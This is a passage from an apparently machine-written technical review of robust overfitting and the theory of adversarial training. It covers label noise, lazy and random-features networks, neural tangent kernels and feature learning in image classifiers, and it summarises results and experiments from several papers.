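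This contradicts the simplest form of the linear prediction. The experiments covered only six strengths of the ℓ2 penalty, mostly ten times apart, so a finer search might narrow the gap. A more basic problem is that the size of a network's weights, unlike that of a linear model's, is a poor guide to its robustness, so these results don't rule out that penalizing the network's response to its input could help.

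### Label noise created by the attack

Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its label. If the change makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the label "cat" becomes slightly less accurate. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that this mismatch causes robust overfitting. If each perturbed image in a group has a 10% chance of truly belonging to another class, giving them all the original label is equivalent to mislabelling about a tenth of the group.

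They proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels when the attacker takes one gradient step against the true label probabilities. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data, the share is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,M.$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image's label is correct, $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the label probabilities change with the input, and $m$ and $M$ are lower and upper limits on their curvature. At small budgets, the bound grows with ε and shrinks as the labels become more certain, but at large budgets the negative term dominates and the bound gives no information. The bound also requires the curvature to stay away from zero around every image, which nobody can check for photographs.

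Their experiments tested both trends on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training ($\varepsilon = 0$) produced no late rise in test error. Under adversarial training, the rise was small or absent at small budgets and grew with the budget. At a fixed budget of 8/255, the rise was smaller when the training set contained only images that a group of networks classified confidently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* also reports much milder overfitting at 2/255 than at 8/255.

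Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of perturbed images without adversarial training. They perturbed the training images once, using a network already trained adversarially, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Test error still rose late in training with perturbations of 16/255, but not with random Gaussian noise, even at a radius of 80/255. The harm therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation, as the label-noise account requires.

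If wrong labels cause robust accuracy to fall late in training, better labels should reduce the fall. Dong and colleagues replaced each label with a mixture of the original and the class probabilities from a network they had already trained adversarially. They used held-out data to choose the mixture and the sharpness of the probabilities. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.4% at the best checkpoint to 41.4% at the end of training with the original labels, and from 49.1% to 48.8% with the new ones. On CIFAR-100, the new labels reduced the drop from 5.0 points to 0.1. Softer labels also discourage a network from becoming overconfident, so the improvement doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong.

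Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training attacks make some images unrecognizable, which supports the label-noise account. The linear classifiers count against it as a complete explanation, because they overfitted even when every perturbed point kept a correct label. Donhauser and colleagues found that without a ridge penalty, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered robust error because the classifier could no longer fit every point, though a tuned penalty lowered it more. Label noise created by attacks probably increases robust overfitting, but it isn't necessary for it, at least in linear models.

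### Following the error through training

The exact formulas for adversarially trained linear models describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes the whole path when stochastic gradient descent uses a new random example at each step. As the dimension grows, the path of robust error converges to the solution of a set of differential equations.

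For squared loss and an ℓ2 attack, each step resembles a step of ridge regression with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty. Let $q = \|\theta\|_2/\sqrt{R}$ be the length of the current weights divided by the square root of the current clean error. With a nominal learning rate $\eta$, the effective values are

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\Big(1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon q\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon/q}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon q}.$$

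With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the effective penalty is 4.1 when $q = 0.1$, 0.46 when $q = 1$ and 0.06 when $q = 10$. The effective learning rate at these values of $q$ is 1.04, 1.4 and 5 times its nominal value. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the weights heavily while they are small relative to the error, and takes larger steps once the model fits well. If $q$ converges, the final weights match those of ridge regression with the limiting penalty. They keep most of the true signal in directions where the inputs vary a lot and suppress it where the inputs vary little.

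Sabelli proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the best weights in adversarial training. Attacked examples still have a positive loss at the best weights, and near the end of training they keep pushing the model away from those weights. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example has zero loss at the true weights, so the random fluctuations die out.

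In these dynamics, smaller steps reduce the fluctuations, which may explain why robust error dropped sharply when Rice and colleagues first cut the learning rate. Ordinary training with noisy labels behaves the same way, so this agreement is weak evidence for the linear model. The equations can't reproduce the later rise in robust error because they use a new example at every step. Without a fixed training set to overfit, no gap can open between training and test error.

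The logistic regression simulations use a fixed training set and reproduce the fall and later rise in robust error, but they don't show a third phase that Dong and colleagues found by training for much longer. With a constant learning rate, the robust error of a fairly large CIFAR-10 network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, while a small network improved throughout. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena, but the longer runs suggest that robust overfitting can be the early part of a double descent over training time, at least for large networks. When the schedule cut the learning rate sharply, the second fall did not appear within 1,000 epochs.

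### What reduces robust overfitting now

Robust overfitting remains a practical problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Another is distillation, which trains a network on the outputs of a robust teacher and closely resembles the relabelling method of Dong and colleagues. Researchers also use stronger data augmentation and penalties that favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. More and colleagues list several newer theories, based on the stability of the training algorithm, its dynamics or the complexity of the functions a robust network must represent.

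*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In the paper's method, BETA, the attacker aims directly at misclassification by raising the score of a wrong class above that of the right one, instead of maximizing the network's own loss. The network still minimizes its usual kind of loss. BETA eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments. If this result holds widely, it is hard to reconcile with label noise as the main cause, because the perturbed images keep their original labels.

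Training on many new images reduces the problem more directly. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, robust error no longer rose steadily late in training, though it swung by almost ten points between checkpoints. Bartoldson and colleagues rarely trained a network on the same generated image twice, which is close to the one-pass training that Sabelli's equations describe, where this kind of overfitting can't occur.

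## Networks whose features stay close to their random start

The solvable models keep their features fixed, so their predictions should hold best in very wide networks whose hidden layers barely change during training. Such networks share some behaviour with the solvable models. For example, fitting noisy labels exactly harms both. But on photographs, a network restricted to its initial features is neither accurate nor robust. This seems to be mainly because those features are random, since features fixed after some training work much better.

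### A network that is linear in its weights

Let $f(x;w)$ be a network's output at input $x$ with weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the initial weights. While the weights stay close to $w_0$,

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \langle \nabla_w f(x;w_0),\, w-w_0\rangle.$$

In lazy training, the network's features of an input $x$ are the entries of the gradient $\varphi(x) = \nabla_w f(x;w_0)$, one for each weight. The random start $w_0$ alone determines these features, and training chooses their coefficients $w-w_0$.

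A two-layer network shows why wide networks can learn with such small movements. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\sigma(\langle w_s,x\rangle),$$

where σ is a ReLU, each $a_s$ is fixed at +1 or −1, and inputs have length 1. If every hidden weight vector $w_s$ moves by $C/\sqrt m$, each unit's contribution changes by at most $C/m$, but together the $m$ units can change the output by up to $C$. The wider the network, the less each vector has to move.

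The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input. In this network, the features of unit $s$ are $a_sx/\sqrt m$ when the unit is active and zero otherwise. A perturbation can switch units on or off, so the worst perturbation varies from image to image, unlike in linear regression. Finding it remains hard, but adversarial training of the linearized network is still a convex problem if the loss is convex in the output. For any fixed perturbation, the loss is then convex in the weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

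The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x') = \langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle$ measures how similar two inputs look to the linearized network. At infinite width, with suitable initialization and a small learning rate λ, the kernel stays constant during training. For squared loss and an initial output of zero, the network after training time $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\lambda\Theta(X,X)t}\big)Y,$$

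where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this formula to compute attacks without access to a trained network. They tested these attacks on wide two-layer networks trained to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that used the network's own gradients, and both eventually drove it to zero. The kernel therefore predicts the weaknesses of lazy networks well. Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's predictions into patterns and found that the ones training fits first tend to be the most robust. But keeping only the robust patterns didn't produce a classifier that was both useful and robust.

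### Random features as a noisy linear model

In the random features model, the first layer doesn't move at all. Hassani and Javanmard solved this model by replacing each ReLU feature with a linear feature plus noise. They split their shifted ReLU into two parts,

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 z + \mu\,\sigma_\perp(z), \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}} \approx 0.30.$$

For a standard Gaussian $z$, the remainder $\sigma_\perp(z)$ has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with $z$. The linear part accounts for about 73% of the feature's variance.

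In high dimensions, the random first-layer vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated. Gaussian equivalence means one can replace these remainders with independent Gaussian noise $u$, so the features $\sigma(Wx)$, where the rows of $W$ are the first-layer vectors, become $\tfrac12Wx + \mu u$. The original and replacement features have nearly the same covariance. They lead to the same errors in the limit because the output is a sum of many small contributions, so by a central limit theorem only means and covariances matter. This argument fails if a few output weights dominate, but Hassani and Javanmard proved that training doesn't produce such weights.

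With output weights θ, true weights β and label noise $\tau^2$, clean error becomes

$$M^2 = \tau^2 + \big\|\tfrac12W^\top\theta-\beta\big\|_2^2 + \mu^2\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

The second term is the error of a linear rule, and the third is the noise the ReLUs add. In this limit, the network therefore predicts like a noisy linear model.

An attack complicates the replacement because perturbing $x$ changes the true remainders but wouldn't change independent noise. Hassani and Javanmard therefore solved for the worst perturbation first and then replaced the features.

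The solution for these networks relies on few units switching on or off under attack. A perturbation δ shifts the units' inputs by $W\delta$, and the squared shifts sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$ times a constant that depends on the ratio $N/d$. With three units per input dimension and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this sum is at most about 1.9, so at most about 190 units can shift by more than 0.1, whether the network has a thousand units or a million. Any other unit that switches must have an input within 0.1 of its switching point before the attack, as about 8% do. If this threshold is lowered as the network grows, both groups become a vanishing share of all units.

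The network is therefore almost linear in the perturbation, and the worst loss on example $i$ is close to $(|r_i| + \varepsilon s_i)^2$, where $r_i$ is the residual and $s_i$ is the length of the input gradient. The proven bound on the error of this approximation shrinks only in proportion to $\log(d)/d^{1/6}$. This expression is about 2.1 at $d = 100$, so the guarantee is weak, although simulations at that size match the final formulas closely.

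The gradient length $s_i$ depends on which units are active for example $i$. A different half of the units is active each time, but in high dimensions $s_i$ comes out nearly the same for almost every example. One value $s$ can then replace them all, and

$$\text{robust error} = M^2 + \varepsilon^2s^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,M\,s.$$

This is the linear regression formula with $s$ in place of the weight norm. Adversarial training therefore penalizes this network's input gradient, just as it penalizes the weight norm in linear regression. The curves of robust error against network width are also based on this formula.

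### When the weights can't move far enough

The random features model has no initial function to unlearn, because training sets all of its output weights. An ordinary network starts out computing a random function, and Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that this can make a lazy network impossible to defend.

They studied the two-layer network above with inputs of length 1 and trained its first layer from standard Gaussian weights. Their result covers every network whose hidden weight vectors all lie within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of their starting values, for a constant $C_0$. With high probability over the random start, moving a given input by a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ changes the predicted class for all of these networks at once. These networks therefore have a robust error of at least 90%, whatever the data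 and training method, including adversarial training.

The proof compares the size of the output, which stays below a constant, with that of its input gradient. The initial gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, since each random weight vector has length about $\sqrt d$ and half of the units are active. In a sufficiently wide network, small weight changes can't remove much of this gradient, and it barely changes when the input moves by $1/\sqrt d$. For a full-size MNIST image, with $d = 784$, the gradient has length about 20, so a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by about 2.

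The theorem requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants that the paper doesn't specify. If those constants were 1, no width would qualify until $d$ reached about three million. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of realistic size.

Wang and colleagues used 12,665 MNIST images of zeros and ones for training and 2,115 for testing. They first trained ordinary networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and stopped training if any weight vector moved more than $C_0/\sqrt m$, for $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network had clean error below 1%. As image resolution rose from 5 × 5 to 28 × 28, the smallest gradient step that changed a prediction shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the image's norm. Networks with a larger $C_0$ were more robust.

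They then trained networks adversarially with PGD, pulling each weight vector back to within a distance $V$ of its starting value after every update. At width 1,000 with $V = 0.316$ ($C_0 = 10$), robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation length of about $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 at full resolution, and reached zero at slightly larger perturbations.

Another test used a fixed perturbation length of 0.2 and full resolution, and varied the width and the radius. Robust accuracy fell quickly to zero when the radius was below about $25/\sqrt m$. Slightly larger radii gave networks that resisted every PGD attack.

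The random initial gradient can roughly explain this threshold. A perturbation of length 0.2 along that gradient changes the output by about 4. If $C_0 = 10$ and few units switch, training can shift the output by at most about 5, and only if every active unit moves directly along the image. Training also has to shift the outputs for zeros and ones in opposite directions. At $C_0 = 25$ the limit is 12.5, which leaves much more room.

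Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime. But the threshold radius they found shrinks with width $m$ like $1/\sqrt m$, as does the radius in their definition of the lazy regime, so a larger constant in that definition may be enough for robustness. At width 1,000, the threshold radius is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. Moving the weights this far can still switch more than half of the units on or off for a given image, because the input to a typical unit is only about 1, and the network is then far from linear in its weights. At width 100,000, the threshold radius is 0.08, and only about 6% of units could switch.

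The theorem casts doubt on an assumption behind an earlier, more optimistic result, though it doesn't contradict the result itself. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of very wide networks nearly reaches the lowest robust training loss available close to the starting weights. Their proof assumes that a robust network exists there, which may be false, given the theorem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* infers that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. This inference goes further than the theorem's proof, which depends on the random initial gradient. A designer can remove that gradient by building the network as the difference between two identical halves, so that its output starts at zero everywhere.

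### What happens to the initial function

Training can also remove the initial function, if it has enough data and the weights can move far enough. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, studied infinite data without label noise, where interpolation can't cause any harm. Their target is a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs, the width grows in proportion to the input dimension, and training involves no attacks. They measured sensitivity as the average squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. For several kinds of network they found that

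$$\text{normalized test error} + \text{normalized sensitivity} = 1.$$

A fully trained network with quadratic units that captures 70% of the target's variance also has 70% of the target's sensitivity. The same proportionality holds for random features at very large width, and for the tangent model without its initial function if the target treats all input directions alike, so it applies to both fixed and learned features. It arises because the average squared gradient of a quadratic function is proportional to its variance, and the variance that a least-squares fit leaves out equals its test error.

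Fixed features therefore add no sensitivity of their own in this task. A model can be less sensitive than the target only by learning less of it, much as adversarially trained linear regression shrinks its weights.

Dohmatob and Bietti also state that including the initial function leaves the tangent model's test error unchanged but adds the initial function's own sensitivity. These claims conflict when the network is at least as wide as the input dimension. The test error is then zero in the limit, so the model must match the target and have the same sensitivity. The tangent features can represent the initial function exactly in this model, so the best fit cancels it. Their simulations do show the added sensitivity. This could happen if they computed sensitivity from weights fitted without the initial function.

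With limited data, the initial function doesn't cancel. After a lazy network with initial output $f_0$ has fitted its training set, the part of $f_0$ that remains is

$$f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X).$$

The initialization's contribution to the trained network's output is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere. The scale of the initialization can therefore reduce robustness when data are scarce, when training stops early or, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, when the weights can't move far enough.

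### Early stopping and the exact fit

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) separates the effect of interpolation from the effect of the initial function. Its deep ReLU networks use the design with two cancelling halves, so they start with zero output. They learn a smooth function from $n$ noisy examples in a fixed dimension $d$, using ordinary training in the lazy regime. The attacker can move a test input by a distance $r$.

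Suppose the true function has $s$ derivatives, in an average sense, where $s$ is at least 1 and greater than $d/2$. Hou and colleagues proved that the best robust error any method can guarantee is of order

$$r^2 + n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

and that a lazy network reaches it if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. The first term is unavoidable because the true function itself can vary over a distance $r$. The second is the usual clean error from limited data. For example, if $d = 2$ and $s = 2$, training should stop at time $\sqrt n$, and a thousand times as much data makes the second term a hundred times smaller.

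If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. The robust error of that fit is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$, so it grows without limit as the number of training points within the attacker's reach does. Both results use the same kernel and the same zero start, so fitting the noise must cause the difference. The robust error still grows without limit when the kernel is designed to make the exact fit's clean error tend to zero.

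*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), by Hao and Zhang, had already extended its linear results to two-layer lazy networks. Hou and colleagues object that the paper's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the kernel model to a linear one.

The proof by Hou and colleagues guarantees the harm only after a very long time, $n^4$ when $d = 2$, but the harm appeared much sooner in their experiments. They computed the kernel's predictions over time for sine functions with one and five inputs and for the diabetes data. In all three cases, robust error fell and then rose. The rise was dramatic for the sine function with one input and levelled off in the other two cases. The robust error of a real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, followed the same U-shaped curve, and the network's predictions ended with sharp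 spikes at the noisy points.

Lazy networks therefore reproduce one pattern from the linear models, in which early stopping protects robustness and fitting noise exactly destroys it. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training also eventually makes lazy networks less robust, so robust overfitting doesn't require learned features. The optimal rate has little bearing on photographs, though, because for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input dimensions, the smoothness condition would require a function with more than 1,500 derivatives.

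### Random features and learned features on images

Practical networks don't keep their initial kernel. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and tracked their kernels on 500 training images. They compared kernels by the cosine between them, which ignores overall size. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two kinds of training led to different kernels. When the researchers switched a network from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50, its kernel changed again, but much less than at the start.

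Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 moved further from its start under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and settled sooner. Its norm also grew much less, and ended orders of magnitude smaller. They suggest that the later phase of adversarial training may be close to linear.

Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training concentrated the final kernel more on its 20 largest eigenvalues, while Loo and colleagues found that it spread the kernel over more directions. Their networks and perturbation budgets differed, which may explain the disagreement.

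To find out which features support robustness, Loo and colleagues froze the kernel at different stages of training and fitted a new linear model to it. They subtracted the frozen network's output, so the new model kept only its features. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, tested with PGD.

| Frozen features | Training of the linear model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
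|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random start | Adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

Adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy, but with the initial features it did no better than guessing. The most likely cause is that random features don't contain enough robust information about the images. The linear model may then do best with weights near zero, as linear classifiers do at large budgets. The initial function can't be the cause, because Loo and colleagues had subtracted it. Interpolation is an unlikely cause, because they describe the model with initial features as failing to learn the dataset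 at all. Keeping features fixed isn't enough to cause the failure, since every row of the table uses fixed features. Loo and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so better ones might improve these two rows, but the gap to the other rows is very large.

Letting the features change again reduced robustness. A linear model fitted to clean images, using the frozen features of a network after ten epochs of adversarial training, reached 62.1% robust accuracy. Training that same network on the same images with ordinary gradient descent, which also changed the features, gave about 45%.

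The 76.2% in the table warrants more caution. It comes from features formed without adversarial examples, yet it is 24 points above adversarial training of the whole network. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this result, and they note that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and may be weaker against these linearized ones. They didn't report a test with the stronger AutoAttack. This problem affects the contrast between random and learned features less, because that contrast also appears in clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack.

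## What changes when the network learns its features

Loo and colleagues could build a robust linear model for CIFAR-10 on the frozen features of a trained network, but not on random features. The exact formulas don't account for what training adds to the features. Theorists have worked out parts of this effect for two-layer networks, either by following the first one or two gradient steps or by using artificial data that contains a few known features.

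### What the solvable models hold fixed

A model on fixed features has the form $f(x)=\langle\theta,\varphi(x)\rangle$, and training chooses only θ. A small perturbation δ changes the output by about $\langle\delta, J(x)^\top\theta\rangle$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. An attacker limited in ℓ2 norm therefore perturbs the input along $J(x)^\top\theta$. Training can reduce the length of this vector or change its direction only by reweighting the rows of $J(x)$, which are fixed.

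In the random features model, those rows are random vectors, which make the network more sensitive to attack than the linear rule it reproduces. A network that trains its first layer can avoid this added sensitivity with two ReLU units, because $\sigma(\langle b,x\rangle)-\sigma(-\langle b,x\rangle)=\langle b,x\rangle$, whose gradient is exactly $b$.

Fixed features also have a fixed covariance. A model most easily learns patterns along which its features vary a lot, so with random features, the labels can't affect which patterns are easiest to learn.

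Vilucchio and colleagues calculated how much the direction of the weights matters for a linear classifier. A label-preserving attack can use only the part of the fitted weights perpendicular to the true weights. Let $\rho$ be the length of that part divided by that of the whole fitted vector. For noiseless labels and ℓ2 attacks, a label-preserving attack with budget ε causes exactly as much error as an unrestricted attack with budget $\rho\varepsilon$. The value of $\rho$ is 0.8 when the cosine between the fitted and true weights is 0.6, and about 0.31 when the cosine is 0.95. Hidden units that turn toward the target could therefore remove much of a network's vulnerability, although the exact relation holds only for linear classifiers.

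### One gradient step toward the target

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) calculated how far one gradient step rotates the hidden units' weight vectors in a two-layer network without adversarial attacks. The number of hidden units $N$ grows together with $n$ and $d$. They update the first layer once, freeze it, and fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

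The first step moves every hidden weight vector along nearly the same line:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} \approx w_j + \eta\,\mu_1 a_j\, g, \qquad g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Here η is the step size, $a_j$ is the unit's initial output weight, and $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation. The vector $g$ averages the inputs, each weighted by its label. If the labels follow a noiseless linear rule with weight vector β of length 1, then $g$ equals β plus an error of squared length about $d/n$. With four examples per input dimension, the squared cosine between $g$ and β is 0.8.

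The step size determines whether this direction stands out from the random weights. Suppose there are also two hidden units per input dimension. The formula of Ba and colleagues then predicts that, in the limit, the strongest direction in the first layer has no correlation with β when $\eta\mu_1=1$. When $\eta\mu_1=2$, one direction separates from the rest, and its squared cosine with β is about 0.61.

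Even then, each unit moves very little, and Ba and colleagues proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps. The steps reduce test error, but they can't bring it below that of the best linear predictor.

A much larger step, of order $\sqrt N$, changes this. Each hidden unit then has a substantial component $\kappa_j$ along β, so its input is $\kappa_j z + r_j$, where $z=\langle\beta,x\rangle$ is the same for all units and $r_j$ is roughly independent Gaussian noise. Averaging the outputs of many units with the same κ removes the noise and leaves a function of $z$. If the activation is the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, and $r_j$ has variance 1, the average is

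$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z+r)\big]=\mathrm{erf}\big(\kappa z/\sqrt3\big).$$

With $\kappa=\sqrt3$, the network reproduces the target $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ exactly. At random initialization, $\kappa$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the average is almost linear in $z$.

The Gaussian replacement fails because it treats the nonlinear part of each unit's output as noise that is independent of the other units. After a large step, the nonlinear parts all vary with $z$, and together they carry information about the target. For the erf target, the best linear predictor leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained, and no ridge regression on the initial features can do better in this limit. Ba and colleagues proved that after one large step, the error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. They proved such a gain only for certain pairs of activation and target, and in general a network needs more than one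 step.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, study the cases between these extremes. Earlier work had shown that for a step of order $N^\alpha$, Gaussian equivalence breaks in stages as α passes 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Moniri and Hassani found that if a first step has exponent $\alpha_1$ and a second has exponent $\alpha_2$, the second adds $\lfloor\alpha_2/(\tfrac12-\alpha_1)\rfloor$ new directions to the first layer. For example, exponents of 0.3 and 0.45 give two new directions. These directions can align with a target that has no linear part, but only if the second step reuses the first step's training data.

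The same alignment undermines the robust-error formula for random features, which assumes that the input gradient has the same length $s$ for almost every input. For a network that has learned $\mathrm{erf}(z)$, the gradient always points along β, but its length falls from 1.13 at $z=0$ to 0.02 at $z=2$. An attacker can therefore do much more damage to inputs near $z=0$, and a single value of $s$ can't capture this difference.

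As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published exact formulas for an adversarially trained two-layer network that learns its features. Sabelli's equations, the newest exact result on adversarial training, allow correlated inputs and two Gaussian classes but describe only a single weight vector.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

For networks that learn features, there are results about attacks, but they are weaker than exact formulas. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) studied targets that depend on the input only through $k$ directions, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. They call the coordinates of $x$ along these directions $x_\parallel$ and the remaining coordinates $x_\perp$. Their main theorem is that if the label and $x_\parallel$ are jointly independent of $x_\perp$, then for squared loss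 and ℓ2 attacks, some predictor that uses only $x_\parallel$ is at least as robust as the best predictor that uses the whole input.

The proof takes any predictor $f$ and averages out the irrelevant coordinates, which gives $h(x_\parallel)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_\parallel]$. Suppose the attacker perturbs only the relevant coordinates, by $\delta_\parallel$. Then, for a given label and given relevant coordinates,

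$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \big(y-h(x_\parallel+\delta_\parallel)\big)^2 + \text{variance of } f \text{ over } x_\perp .$$

The averaged predictor $h$ has only the first term, so this limited attack hurts $f$ at least as much as it hurts $h$. An unrestricted attack can do more damage to $f$ but not to $h$, because $h$ ignores $x_\perp$. The linear regression model contains a special case of this result, since its best weights under attack are the true weights scaled down. The averaging argument also works for any loss convex in the prediction, such as logistic loss, but not for classification error.

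The theorem suggests a two-stage procedure. Ordinary training of the first layer finds the relevant directions, and adversarial training of the output weights then fits a robust function of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for the second stage doesn't depend on $d$, provided the first stage has covered the relevant directions well enough and the budget stays constant. Under these conditions, the sample size needed for robust training grows with dimension at the same rate as for ordinary training.

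The bound on the number of second-stage examples can still be very large. If the learner is compared only with polynomials of fixed degree, halving the tolerated excess error multiplies the bound by about four. If it is compared with a broad class of smooth predictors, there are two relevant directions, and the lowest possible robust error exceeds the tolerance, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about four million. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say that a more careful analysis might improve these bounds.

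The number of examples the first stage needs depends on the target. For polynomials of a single direction, known algorithms need a number roughly proportional to $d$, while the paper's algorithm for several directions needs about $d^2$. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reduces this to order $d$ for ordinary learning of generic targets. Its method trains the first layer for an intermediate time, because stopping too soon leaves noise in the weights and stopping too late makes every unit align with the most dominant directions and miss the others. Using this method as the first stage here would still require a proof that its weights cover the relevant directions as evenly as the robust second stage needs.

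#### Why this doesn't contradict the linear sample-size gap

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in $d$ dimensions, a robust classifier can need about $\sqrt d$ training examples even when a single example is enough for an accurate one. In their task, a learner can classify clean inputs accurately with a poor estimate of the true mean vector. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the weights learned from one training example have a cosine of only 0.16 with that vector, yet they classify nearly all clean inputs correctly. Robustness requires a better estimate and therefore more examples.

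In the regression tasks of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, ordinary learning already requires an accurate estimate of the direction, which takes at least about $d$ examples, so the learner has the estimate it needs when robust training starts. The attacks also differ, because a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations whose Euclidean length grows with dimension, while the multi-index theorem assumes a constant limit on that length.

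#### Where the assumptions fail

Both the independence assumption and the ℓ2 norm matter, even for a linear target. For correlated Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the best robust weights are $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma u$, up to scale, where $u$ is the true direction and λ grows with the budget. If $u$ puts equal weight on two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 0.1, then at λ = 0.1 the attack shrinks the first weight by 9% and the second by half, so the best direction is no longer $u$. An ℓ∞ attack instead subtracts the same amount from every weight, which turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into, say, $(0.5, 0.7)$. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues present both examples without label noise, in which case the direction changes only once the budget passes a threshold. With noisy labels, it changes at any budget.

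Photographs under the standard attack violate both conditions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the perturbation is usually bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which features an image classifier should use.

#### Ordinary training first

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the two-stage idea with 100 hidden units, 100 input dimensions and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The target was a ReLU, a tanh or a quadratic function of one direction. Adversarial training of all layers from a random start gave clearly higher robust error than starting from the true direction. Starting from an ordinarily trained first layer also reduced the error considerably. Every training step used fresh data, so limited data can't explain the difference, and adversarial training seems to be worse than ordinary training at finding the direction in this setting.

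They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One group of networks had 11 epochs of adversarial training, and the other had 10 ordinary epochs followed by 10 adversarial ones, using about the same amount of compute.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, adversarial from the start | Robust accuracy, ordinary then adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 93.8% |
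| 0.3 | 82% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 75.3% |

These are averages of three short runs. Shaeiri and colleagues reached 90% at a budget of 0.4, so none of the networks in the last row was close to the best possible. Starting from an ordinarily trained network failed in their experiments. It may have helped here mainly by making a difficult optimization easier, in which case the improvement would be little evidence about the quality of the features.

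### When ordinary training learns fragile features

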